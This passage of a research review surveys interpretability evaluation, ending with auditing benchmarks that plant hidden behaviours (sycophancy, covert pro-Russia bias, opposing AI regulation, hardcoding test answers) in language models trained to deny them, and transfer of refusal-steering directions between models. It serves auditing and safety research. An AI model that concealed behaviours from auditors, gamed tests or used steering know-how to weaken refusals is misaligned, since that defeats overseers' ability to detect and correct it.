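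Under deletion, attention beat gradients for nearly every combination of model and task, so this ranking transferred fairly well. The exceptions include Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI (85.2% for attention, 97.2% for gradients) and Mistral on news topics (51.7% and 60.7%). Under replacement, gradients beat attention for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, 83.4% to 42.6%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend gradients for classifying topics, which is odd, because attention won on news topics for six of the seven models under deletion.

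The wording of the prompt can also change which explanation method scores best. For GPT-2 on short reviews, attention led by 10.7 points with one prompt and trailed by 11.8 with another. GPT-2 is a poor test case for some tasks, since it got only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI right, which is about chance for three answers.

BERT is small enough that slower explanation methods can be run on it. Ranked by sufficiency, the methods came out in the order LIME, Integrated Gradients, attention, gradients on short reviews. The order on long reviews was gradients, attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.8. The short-review order is weak evidence because only LIME significantly beat random tokens on any of those reviews, and it did so on just 11% of them.

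Results in six other languages also varied by model. Qwen had the highest win rate for attention on German (82.7%) and Turkish (79.3%), and Llama 3.1 on French (80.8%). GPT-2 scored 65.4% on Hindi but 15.8% on French, even though it splits Hindi into far more pieces, so tokenisation alone doesn't explain the differences. The reviews also differed between languages. When Basu and Chakraborty translated the same 200 English reviews into French and German, GPT-2 did slightly better on French (37.6% against 34.1%), although it had done much worse on the original French reviews. The results therefore don't show that attention works better in some languages than in others.

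### Words, pairs of words and phrases

Scores for single words can fail to show how two texts relate. Suppose a model must decide whether "a man is asleep on a bench" contradicts "a man is running a race". A token explanation might score "asleep" and "running" separately. A token-interaction explanation scores the two words as a pair, and a span-interaction explanation scores a pair of phrases, such as "asleep on a bench" and "running a race".

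Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared these three kinds of explanation on two language models, BERT and BART, and two tasks, SNLI (similar to e-SNLI) and FEVER (checking a claim against evidence). They produced each kind of explanation from Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients, which gives 12 cases for each property.

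A pair of phrases contains more words than a single token, so removing the top item from each explanation would remove more text for phrase pairs. Sun and colleagues therefore count the tokens in the top phrase pairs, then take items from the top of the other two lists until they reach the same number of tokens.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Tokens won 7 of 12 cases and pairs of tokens won 5 |
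| Sufficiency | Pairs of phrases won 7 of 12 and tokens won 3 |
| Simulatability, measured with a second model that predicts the first | Pairs of phrases won 9 of 12 |
| Agreement with words that people marked | Both kinds of pairs beat tokens |
| Simplicity (importance concentrated on a few items) | Tokens and pairs of phrases were similar, and both beat pairs of tokens |

The best base technique depended on the model. For token explanations, attention gave the highest comprehensiveness on BERT, and Shapley values the highest on BART. No technique consistently did best on sufficiency, but Integrated Gradients consistently gave the best pairs of phrases for simulatability.

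Pairs of phrases often failed to beat random words on FEVER, which weakens the sufficiency result. The deletion tests also break each pair into separate words, so they can't show whether the model combined the two phrases. Both tasks involve comparing two texts, where interactions should help most, so the advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

### Finding the parts that perform a task

Other methods try to locate the parts of a model that produce an answer. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares these methods on GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The other tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy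 and hard school science questions.

The benchmark's circuit track is about finding a small set of components and connections, called a circuit, that performs the task. To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues run the model on the original prompt but replace everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt, for example one with the names swapped. A good circuit still gives the original answer. Its faithfulness is

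f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one, and "nothing" means replacing every component.

They calculate f for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them and plot it against size. CPR is the area under this curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If one method's circuits have f = 1.5 at every size and another's have f = 0.9, the first method has the better CPR (1.5 against 0.9), but the second has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.5). A circuit's f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. CPR is therefore better suited to finding the parts that help, and CMD to describing everything the model does.

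Exact patching replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates that effect by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient. EAP-IG changes either the inputs or each layer's activations in several steps and averages the gradient over them, as Integrated Gradients does. NAP-IG scores neurons instead of connections, and UGS learns which connections the model doesn't need.

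| Task | Model | Best CPR | Best CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | Exact patching, 2.30 | Exact patching, 0.02 |
| Names | Qwen | Both EAP-IG versions, 1.63 | EAP-IG (activations), 0.01 |
| Names | Gemma | EAP-IG (inputs), 3.20 | EAP-IG (activations), 0.03 |
| Names | Llama | EAP-IG (inputs), 2.08 | EAP and both EAP-IG versions, 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama | EAP-IG (inputs), 0.99 | Both EAP-IG versions, 0.00 |
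| Colours | Qwen | UGS, 1.17 | EAP-IG (activations), 0.05 |
| Colours | Gemma | NAP-IG, 1.71 | EAP-IG (inputs), 0.06 |
| Colours | Llama | NAP-IG, 1.87 | EAP, 0.09 |
| Easy science | Gemma | EAP-IG (activations), 1.70 | EAP and both EAP-IG versions, 0.04 |
| Easy science | Llama | EAP-IG (inputs), 1.04 | EAP and EAP-IG (inputs), 0.11 |
| Hard science | Llama | EAP-IG (inputs), 0.98 | EAP, 0.18 |

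EAP-IG with inputs has the best average on both measures. Its average CPR is 1.56, against 0.93 for plain EAP, so it is a sensible default if CPR matters. On CMD, it averages 0.068 and plain EAP averages 0.075, so plain EAP does almost as well and needs less compute. A method's results can also differ greatly between the two measures. NAP-IG had the best CPR on colour questions for Gemma and Llama, but a poor CMD of about 0.3.

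Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen for the same task. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. Exact patching also changes one connection at a time, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination.

Another test used a small model trained to implement a known circuit. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification of the circuit's connections, EAP-IG scored 0.81 with activations and 0.71 with inputs. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random control's 0.44. These results come from a single model, the only one in the track whose circuit is known.

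Mueller and colleagues report results for only 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Some are missing because GPT-2 can't do most of the tasks. Gemma and Qwen were left out of the arithmetic test because they split numbers into digits. Llama is the only model tested on arithmetic and hard science, so differences between those tasks and the others could be specific to Llama.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that used this benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised the best CPR on names from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen, but it submitted results for only three combinations of model and task. Another team dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on colour questions for Llama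 its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

A third team's method, which traces whole paths through the model, shows how testing on only one model can mislead. On the names task, its CPR was 2.24 on GPT-2, close to the best, but only 0.35 on Qwen, where random circuits score 0.28. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best and that the best choice seems to depend on the measure.

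Results for newer methods are mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that the RelP method had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two, but only for Llama 3.1. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a new method with an existing one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. The new method had a much better average CMD (about 0.24 against 0.92), but MAttr had the better CPR, mostly because its circuits favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did.

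A model's architecture may help predict how easy its circuits are to find. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) studied three kinds of circuit in six models. In models with grouped-query attention, a design that saves computation by sharing parts of the attention calculation, circuits were concentrated in one or two attention heads and stayed stable across inputs. Models of similar size with standard attention had more diffuse circuits. Testers can check which design a model uses in advance, but the study doesn't show that circuit-finding methods rank differently under the two designs.

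### Finding where a model stores a variable

The benchmark's other track is about finding where a model stores a particular piece of information. For example, adding 17 and 25 means carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If certain features in the model store the carry, copying their values from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

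Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in the model's activations that make these swaps work. The other methods select from existing neurons or sparse autoencoder features, or copy the whole activation vector. The table shows the average score over layers, with the best layer in brackets. For the science questions, the variables are the position of the right answer in the list and the letter the model gives.

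| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, easy science | Gemma | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Answer letter, easy science | Llama | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Answer position, easy science | Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer position, easy science | Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
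| Carry | Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry | Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average score in every case except the carry in Gemma, where every method scores at chance. This may be because Gemma splits numbers into single-digit tokens, or neither model may store a carry in a form that these methods can find. Autoencoder features generally do no better than ordinary neurons in any model. Which method scores best can depend on the choice of layer. For the answer letter, copying the whole vector at the best layer beats DAS because it moves everything in that layer, including the letter. Copying the whole vector does worse on answer position, where the swap has to move one variable and leave others unchanged.

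In the competition, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. On Llama, the score for a city's continent rose from 75 to 84 and for its country from 58 to 70, but the score for the carry didn't improve. Arad and colleagues warn that a method that is flexible enough can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, so these gains need further checks. The team didn't submit results for Gemma.

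### When one method keeps winning

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence from the prompt through the intermediate sentences of an answer, rather than directly from the prompt to the final answer. In sentence-deletion tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with two datasets, five base attribution methods and two measures, adding the attribution graph improved results in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. It also improved results in every comparison on maths problems and on smaller models from the same two families.

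In both this result and the success of DAS, the best method can do something the others can't. The graph takes the intermediate sentences into account. DAS can learn new directions that fit the variable, while the neuron and autoencoder methods use training examples only to choose among existing features. Such an advantage can plausibly hold across models. The rankings were less stable among EAP, its variants and exact patching, which all estimate the effects of the same components in different ways.

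### Descriptions of features

Researchers often use a language model to describe sparse autoencoder features. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, and another scores how well the description predicts the feature's activity. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scores depend on four factors: the text corpus, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the description, and the wording. They compared these effects with that of changing the autoencoder's architecture, using features from the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

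They measured reliability as

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

where the variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the tester changes a choice. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores. Below, "simulation" means predicting activity token by token, and "detection" means picking out the texts that activate the feature.

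| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Describing model | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Together, the four choices accounted for more variance than architecture did on every measure and for both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Someone who picks features to study from a single draw is therefore choosing almost at random.

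van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that comparisons of architectures are unreliable, but the random draw is less of a problem there. Such comparisons use averages over many features, and with 250 features, independent errors in the average are about 16 times smaller than in a single score. The corpus is a bigger concern because it can shift all the scores together. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora, so two papers that used different corpora could report different averages for the same autoencoder.

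More draws can help with individual features too. If the draws are independent, averaging ten of them would raise the reliability of detection on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.68. Simulation had no measurable reliability across draws, so there is no reason to expect averaging to improve it in the same way. The study used one layer per model and one scoring model, and other layers or scoring models could give different proportions.

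### Carrying a finding to another model

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that some findings carry over between models. The study used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 110 ordered pairs. One finding was a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. The study also tested directions that identify correct answers and positive reviews.

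To carry a direction over, they ran both models on the same unlabeled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then applied the map to the direction and measured

recovery = (effect of carried direction − no change) / (effect of the target's own direction − no change),

where "no change" is the result without any added direction. If the target's own direction raises refusals from 0% to 80% and the carried one raises them to 40%, recovery is 50%. The table gives average recovery, except for reviews, where it gives accuracy. The target's own direction classified 89.5% of reviews correctly.

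| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Science answers | TruthfulQA answers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like those for the task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions raised refusal recovery to 102%.

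The map can carry a direction only if its training prompts vary along that direction. If a model has two activations and the second is constant on every training prompt, the map learns nothing about the second and turns a direction along it into zero. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score from 0 to 1. Refusal recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8. They argue that poor coverage explains why, in their earlier work, maps fitted on one subject failed on others.

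This kind of transfer differs from ranking transfer. Suppose method A finds a direction in each of two models, and these directions raise refusals by 80 points in the first model and 50 points in the second. Method B's directions raise them by 60 points in both, so A ranks higher on the first model and B on the second. Both methods' directions could still carry over with 100% recovery, because recovery compares a carried direction only with the one the same method finds in the target model.

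Armstrong and colleagues used one method for each kind of direction, so their experiment can't rank methods. They also left out targets on which the method failed, such as Mistral, which refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with and whose own direction had little effect. The same settings didn't always work across models. The refusal direction for the largest Qwen model worked only when they used a later layer, and they set the strength separately for each target.

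Carrying a refusal direction also saves little work. A direction built in the target from the same 32 prompts recovered 97% of the full effect, compared with 103% for the carried one. Carrying helped more with science answers, where the carried direction recovered 88% without any labels from the target, while a direction built from the target's own unlabeled data did worse than no direction. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test circuits or sparse autoencoder features, which may need a different kind of map.

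## Tests on language models with planted behaviours

Researchers can plant a rule in a language model, then check whether an explanation method leads someone to that rule. They can also plant a different rule in each of hundreds of models, which reveals any method that ignores the model it is meant to explain. AI safety researchers often call models with planted behaviours "model organisms".

The answer key is less exact than for a hand-built network, because nobody knows how the trained weights carry out the rule. But these are real language models, and the planted behaviour can resemble something an auditor would want to catch, such as a hidden political loyalty.

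The tests also need a black-box baseline, the score someone could reach from inputs and outputs alone. Suppose a model recommends used cars and rejects new ones, and an auditor who can see its activations works this out. The activations may not have helped, because the auditor could have spotted the pattern in a few answers or asked the model for its reasons. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call it the elicitation confounder when a white-box tool gets credit for information that prompting alone would have produced.

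### The tools

The last step of a language model converts the activations of the final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a 26-layer model had to decide whether to buy a car. The early layers gave mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, but by layer 12 the top token was "yes".

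An activation oracle is a second language model that takes activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained oracles on about a million questions with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive. They then tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. In one test, the model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box technique. The oracles beat the earlier white-box techniques on all three kinds of secret tested, but matched or beat the best black-box technique on only two.

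Attribution patching estimates the results of exact patching by multiplying a change in activation by a gradient. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The paper compared both methods with exact patching on a names task like the one in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. That was an extreme case, but relevance patching was also more accurate overall on all eight models tested, which came from four families.

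Diffing compares a model with a reference model, usually the same model before its latest training. The tester runs both on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other, which removes much of what the two models have in common. The tester can then apply the logit lens or an activation oracle to the difference.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used diffing on 33 planted-behaviour models built from seven base models. The team averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. For a model with a planted preference for cats, the words closest to the average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent given such results did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the training,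 and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

### Pando's 720 models

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Each copy follows its own randomly drawn decision tree to answer yes or no to a case described by ten fields. The cases are about buying a car, choosing a film or deciding whether a request breaks a safety policy. Five fields have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as price.

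The trees have a depth of 1 to 4, which is the number of fields they use. A tree of depth 1 might accept every used car. A tree of depth 2 might accept used cars under $40,000 and new cars over $60,000.

The models also differ in how they explain their answers. When prompted to continue after "yes, because", a third of them give true reasons and another third confidently cite fields that play no part in the rule. The rest were not trained to give reasons. With 20 models for each combination of topic, depth and type of reasons, there are 3 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 720 models in total.

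The test runs as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5.1, receives ten random cases with the planted model's answers, and in most versions the output of one tool on those cases.
2. It writes down its best guess at the rule.
3. A second language model, GPT-4.1, applies that rule to 90 other cases.
4. The score is the share of these cases on which the result matches the planted model's answer.

Only the tool output changes between methods, so a difference in scores should come from the tool.

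### The most a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let D be the labelled examples, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Write A(D, V) for the best accuracy anyone could reach on new cases from the examples and reasons, and A(D, V, W) for the best accuracy with the tool as well. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2).

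The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much, on average, the tool reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the reasons and the new case. The left side is never negative because an observer can always ignore the tool.

To see where the right side comes from, suppose an observer thinks the answer is "yes" with probability p. The best guess is the more likely answer, which is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. If the tool moves the observer's probability from p to q, the chance of guessing right can rise by at most |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality limits |q − p| to the square root of half the divergence between the two probabilities. Averaging the divergence over the tool's possible outputs gives the mutual information.

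For example, suppose "yes" and "no" look equally likely until the tool changes the probability of "yes" to 0.6 half the time and 0.4 the other half. The best possible accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The mutual information is 0.0201, using natural logarithms, so the limit on the gain is √(0.0201/2), or 10.03 percentage points, just above the actual gain of 10.

The gain can also fall well short of the limit. If the probability of "yes" moves from 0.9 to either 0.8 or 1.0, the observer has learned something but still guesses "yes", so accuracy doesn't change. And if the stated reasons already reveal the whole rule, the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve accuracy.

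### Pando's results

Here are the average accuracies, in percent, over all topics and depths:

| Information beyond the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Autoencoder features, chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
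| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Nothing, but tree voting makes the predictions | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When reasons were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points over the examples alone, while the other white-box tools added at most half a point. When the reasons were true, asking the model worked best, but its accuracy was still only 81.8%, perhaps because each reason covers one path through the tree and the testers cut each reason off after ten tokens.

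The white-box versions had no access to the stated reasons, so these results compare a tool with the reasons. The bound concerns how much a tool adds to the reasons, which these results don't measure.

The last row, tree voting, is a harder baseline for the gradient methods to beat. This program draws 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten examples and lets the rest vote. It uses nothing from inside the model, but it did about as well as plain gradients, and with misleading reasons it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. It has an unfair advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is one. Still, its scores suggest that better reasoning about the same ten examples could provide much of the gain that comes from gradients.

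The methods' accuracy also fell as the trees got deeper. Without reasons, relevance patching scored 90.4% for rules with two fields, against 83.9% from the examples alone. With four fields, the scores were 60.8% and 57.2%. Relevance patching still helped identify the right fields in these deeper trees, raising the F1 score from 34.0 to 56.7. This score combines the share of named fields that were right with the share of right fields that were named. But a tree of depth 4 has 15 branching points, and ten examples aren't enough to determine all the thresholds.

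The next table gives accuracy by topic for the models with no training in giving reasons:

| Information beyond the ten examples | Cars | Films | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 80.6 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Plain gradients | 76.7 | 76.3 | 80.5 |
| The model's stated reasons | 75.8 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| Autoencoder features, chosen by gradient | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.5 |
| Tokens closest to the activations | 75.1 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
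| Logit lens | 74.2 | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.0 | 71.2 | 75.6 |
| Nothing | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.8 |

The top three rows are the same for every topic. The rank correlation over all eight rows is 0.99 between cars and films and 0.64 between cars and safety policy. The lower value comes entirely from the bottom five rows, which are within about 2.5 points of each other on every topic. Each score has a 90% interval of about 4 points either way, so chance could easily reorder those five rows.

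The size of the advantage varied more than the ranking. In the main experiment, the training cases used about 1,000 different wordings and the test used a new one. When Zhong and colleagues instead trained and tested car models on a single wording, relevance patching's lead over the examples alone fell from 6.3 points to 2.2, and plain gradients' lead fell from 2.4 to 0.5.

### Why the other tools failed

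A useful tool should give a field a higher score when the planted rule depends on it. Zhong and colleagues checked this on the 80 car models without training in reasons, using the five fields with two values. They calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from which field was being scored, and how much more came from whether that field was in the rule.

| Tool | Which field it is | Whether it is in the rule |
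|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradients | 0.053 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.023 |
| Most active autoencoder features | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| Most distinctive autoencoder features | 0.329 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder features, chosen by gradient | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The logit lens and most of the autoencoder tools mainly detected what the text was about. The descriptions of the most distinctive features mentioned the car's condition 123 times on average when the rule used it and 110 times when it didn't. They never mentioned the car's colour. Features about a car's condition are active whenever the text describes it, whether or not the decision depends on it. Gradients measure how the output responds to a field, which is much closer to what the test checks.

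This account is convincing for the logit lens, but the autoencoder result may have another explanation. Zhong and colleagues counted features whose written descriptions mention a field, so they would miss a feature that tracks the rule but has a vague description. The autoencoders were also trained on the original Gemma model, before it learned any of the rules, so they may have no features for those rules. Mixing general text into the models' training, which might have kept them closer to the original, didn't help.

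Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours looking for a better method. It tried 78 versions, including some that used autoencoder features and attention weights. The best one beat relevance patching by 1 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error, and used no new kind of signal.

### AuditBench

An auditor of a real model doesn't get a list of ten fields, and may not know which outputs to examine. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open task. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and arguing against specific AI regulations. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways, for 56 models in all.

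An AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards) investigates each model, then makes ten guesses about that model's behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were black-box. One of them has the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write those texts itself, the tool made no difference, and in two thirds of the runs that offered this version, the agent never used it. When another language model wrote up to 100 varied texts at a time for the agent, success rose to 58.0%. How the tool was set up therefore mattered more than the choice between most tools.

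How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. Some models learned from documents describing the behaviour, and others from conversations that showed it. All of them then had either weaker or stronger training to deny it. The table gives the average effect of five white-box tools, including the logit lens, autoencoders and activation oracles:

| Target learned from | Training to deny the behaviour | Change from chat alone, in points |
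|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Someone who tested only the models in the first row would conclude that white-box tools help. But on the models in the last row, 9 of the 12 tools (white-box and otherwise) did worse than plain chat, and the best tool beat it by 2.1 points. The text-continuation tool reached 86.6% on the first-row models, so its high average also depends on which models the benchmark includes.

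A tool can lower the agent's success rate by distracting it. One tool pushed the target's activations towards honesty, and the target then often claimed to have faults it didn't have. The agent pursued these false claims, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the tool found useful evidence but the agent didn't use it. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, autoencoders found features about programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A low score in their benchmark can therefore mean that the tool found nothing or that the agent misread what it found.

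Autoencoders did help with the model that argues against AI regulation. When the model had learned this behaviour from documents and had weaker denial training, chat alone found it in 1 of 16 runs, and autoencoders raised that to 8. But activation oracles found it in 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools each found it in 15.

### Matching the strength of the behaviour

The four kinds of model in AuditBench may also differ in how strongly they show their planted behaviour. If a tool finds the behaviour more often in model A than in model B, this may be because A shows it in 90% of its answers and B in 30%.

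Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this difference. They planted three harmless behaviours in two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models trained on a given behaviour showed it about equally often. With OLMo, for example, the rates on relevant prompts were 23% to 31% for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines.

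They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, and that an AI investigator couldn't easily guess it from ordinary outputs. Some of the submarine models failed the second check, so the main comparisons leave them out. The full set has 61 models, including repeats with the training data in a different order.

Another 96 models were distilled, meaning that each learned its behaviour by imitating the answers of a model built on the other base model. An investigator using activation oracles on differences from a reference model identified the right behaviour in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the distilled ones. The distilled models scored lower for every behaviour and both base models, by 5 to 55 points. These scores are somewhat generous because Szablewski and colleagues used whichever of two layers worked better for each model.

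The logit lens gives an extreme example of how much the training method can matter. The next table covers five OLMo models with the submarine habit. Its last two columns give the total probability the lens placed on relevant words, using differences from the reference model.

| Training method | Answers with submarines | Second-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model's normal later training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
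| Separate training on preferred answers, plus unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Separate training on preferred answers | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Separate training on conversations, plus unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Separate training on conversations | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the bottom-row model scores 20 times as high as the top-row model, although it mentions submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, the bottom-row model has the lowest score of the five. Two testers who each looked at a different one of these layers could reach opposite conclusions about which model is easier to read.

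The ranking of the training methods often changed with the behaviour. In some cases, such as the cake beliefs, it also changed with the base model, though for Italian food it was similar across base models. The clearest pattern was that models which learned the behaviour during their normal later training were usually among the hardest to interpret. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so randomness in training doesn't explain the gaps between methods. But Szablewski and colleagues had the resources to check this only for the cake beliefs, which were hard to detect anyway.

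These are rankings of models by how easy they are to read. The study doesn't produce a comparable ranking of the tools, because it scores the logit lens by probability, the oracles by the share of correct identifications and another tool on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Stable in one study, unstable in the others

Pando's ranking of methods held across three topics, while the other two studies found that results changed with the training. Pando varied the rules and topics but used one base model and much the same training throughout. Every topic has ten fields of the same two types, so changing from cars to films mostly changes the words. Its 720 models are good evidence about new decision trees in this Gemma model, but they can't show how much the ranking would change with another base model.

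AuditBench varied the behaviour and the training on one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues also released copies based on Qwen 3 but reported no tool results for them. *The Model Organism Lottery* varied the behaviour, the training and the base model, but used small models and only three behaviours.

The studies also tested mostly different tools. Pando found that gradient-based methods did best, but neither of the other studies tested them as explanations. Pando in turn did not test activation oracles or diffing. Gradient-based methods need a particular output to explain, which in Pando is the choice between yes and no. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would first have to find an output that shows it.

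The papers overlap mainly in testing autoencoders, and their results on these agree. Autoencoders added nothing in Pando and little in AuditBench. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, only 1 of 12 Gemma models scored above the noise on unrelated prompts, and barely (0.062 against a threshold of 0.057). This is fairly good evidence against using ready-made autoencoders with automatic labels to find planted behaviours. It is weaker evidence against autoencoders trained on the altered model itself.

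The logit lens failed in Pando and AuditBench but sometimes gave strong results in *The Model Organism Lottery*, probably because that paper compared the planted model with a reference model. Pando and AuditBench used the lens without a reference. In the submarine example, the lens scored 0.687 on the difference between the two models and about 0.00001 on the planted model alone.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

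These benchmarks matter mainly because people hope to find behaviours that nobody planted. Minder and colleagues doubt that planted behaviours are a good substitute for those. They suspect that training on a single narrow subject makes the model overfit and leaves a constant trace, even on unrelated text. When they removed the trace, the models did worse on the planted subject and better on other text. Mixing unrelated data into the training also mostly removed the trace.

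Szablewski and colleagues got a less consistent result from mixing. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Matching behaviour strength may partly explain this. Minder and colleagues note that mixing sometimes stopped a model from learning the planted behaviour properly, so some of their weaker traces may have come from weaker behaviour.

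Planted behaviours seem to be better stand-ins for natural ones when the model learns them during its normal training or from another model's answers. These behaviours were usually harder to detect. But nobody has measured on the same scale how easy natural behaviours are to detect, which would require a natural behaviour with a known explanation.

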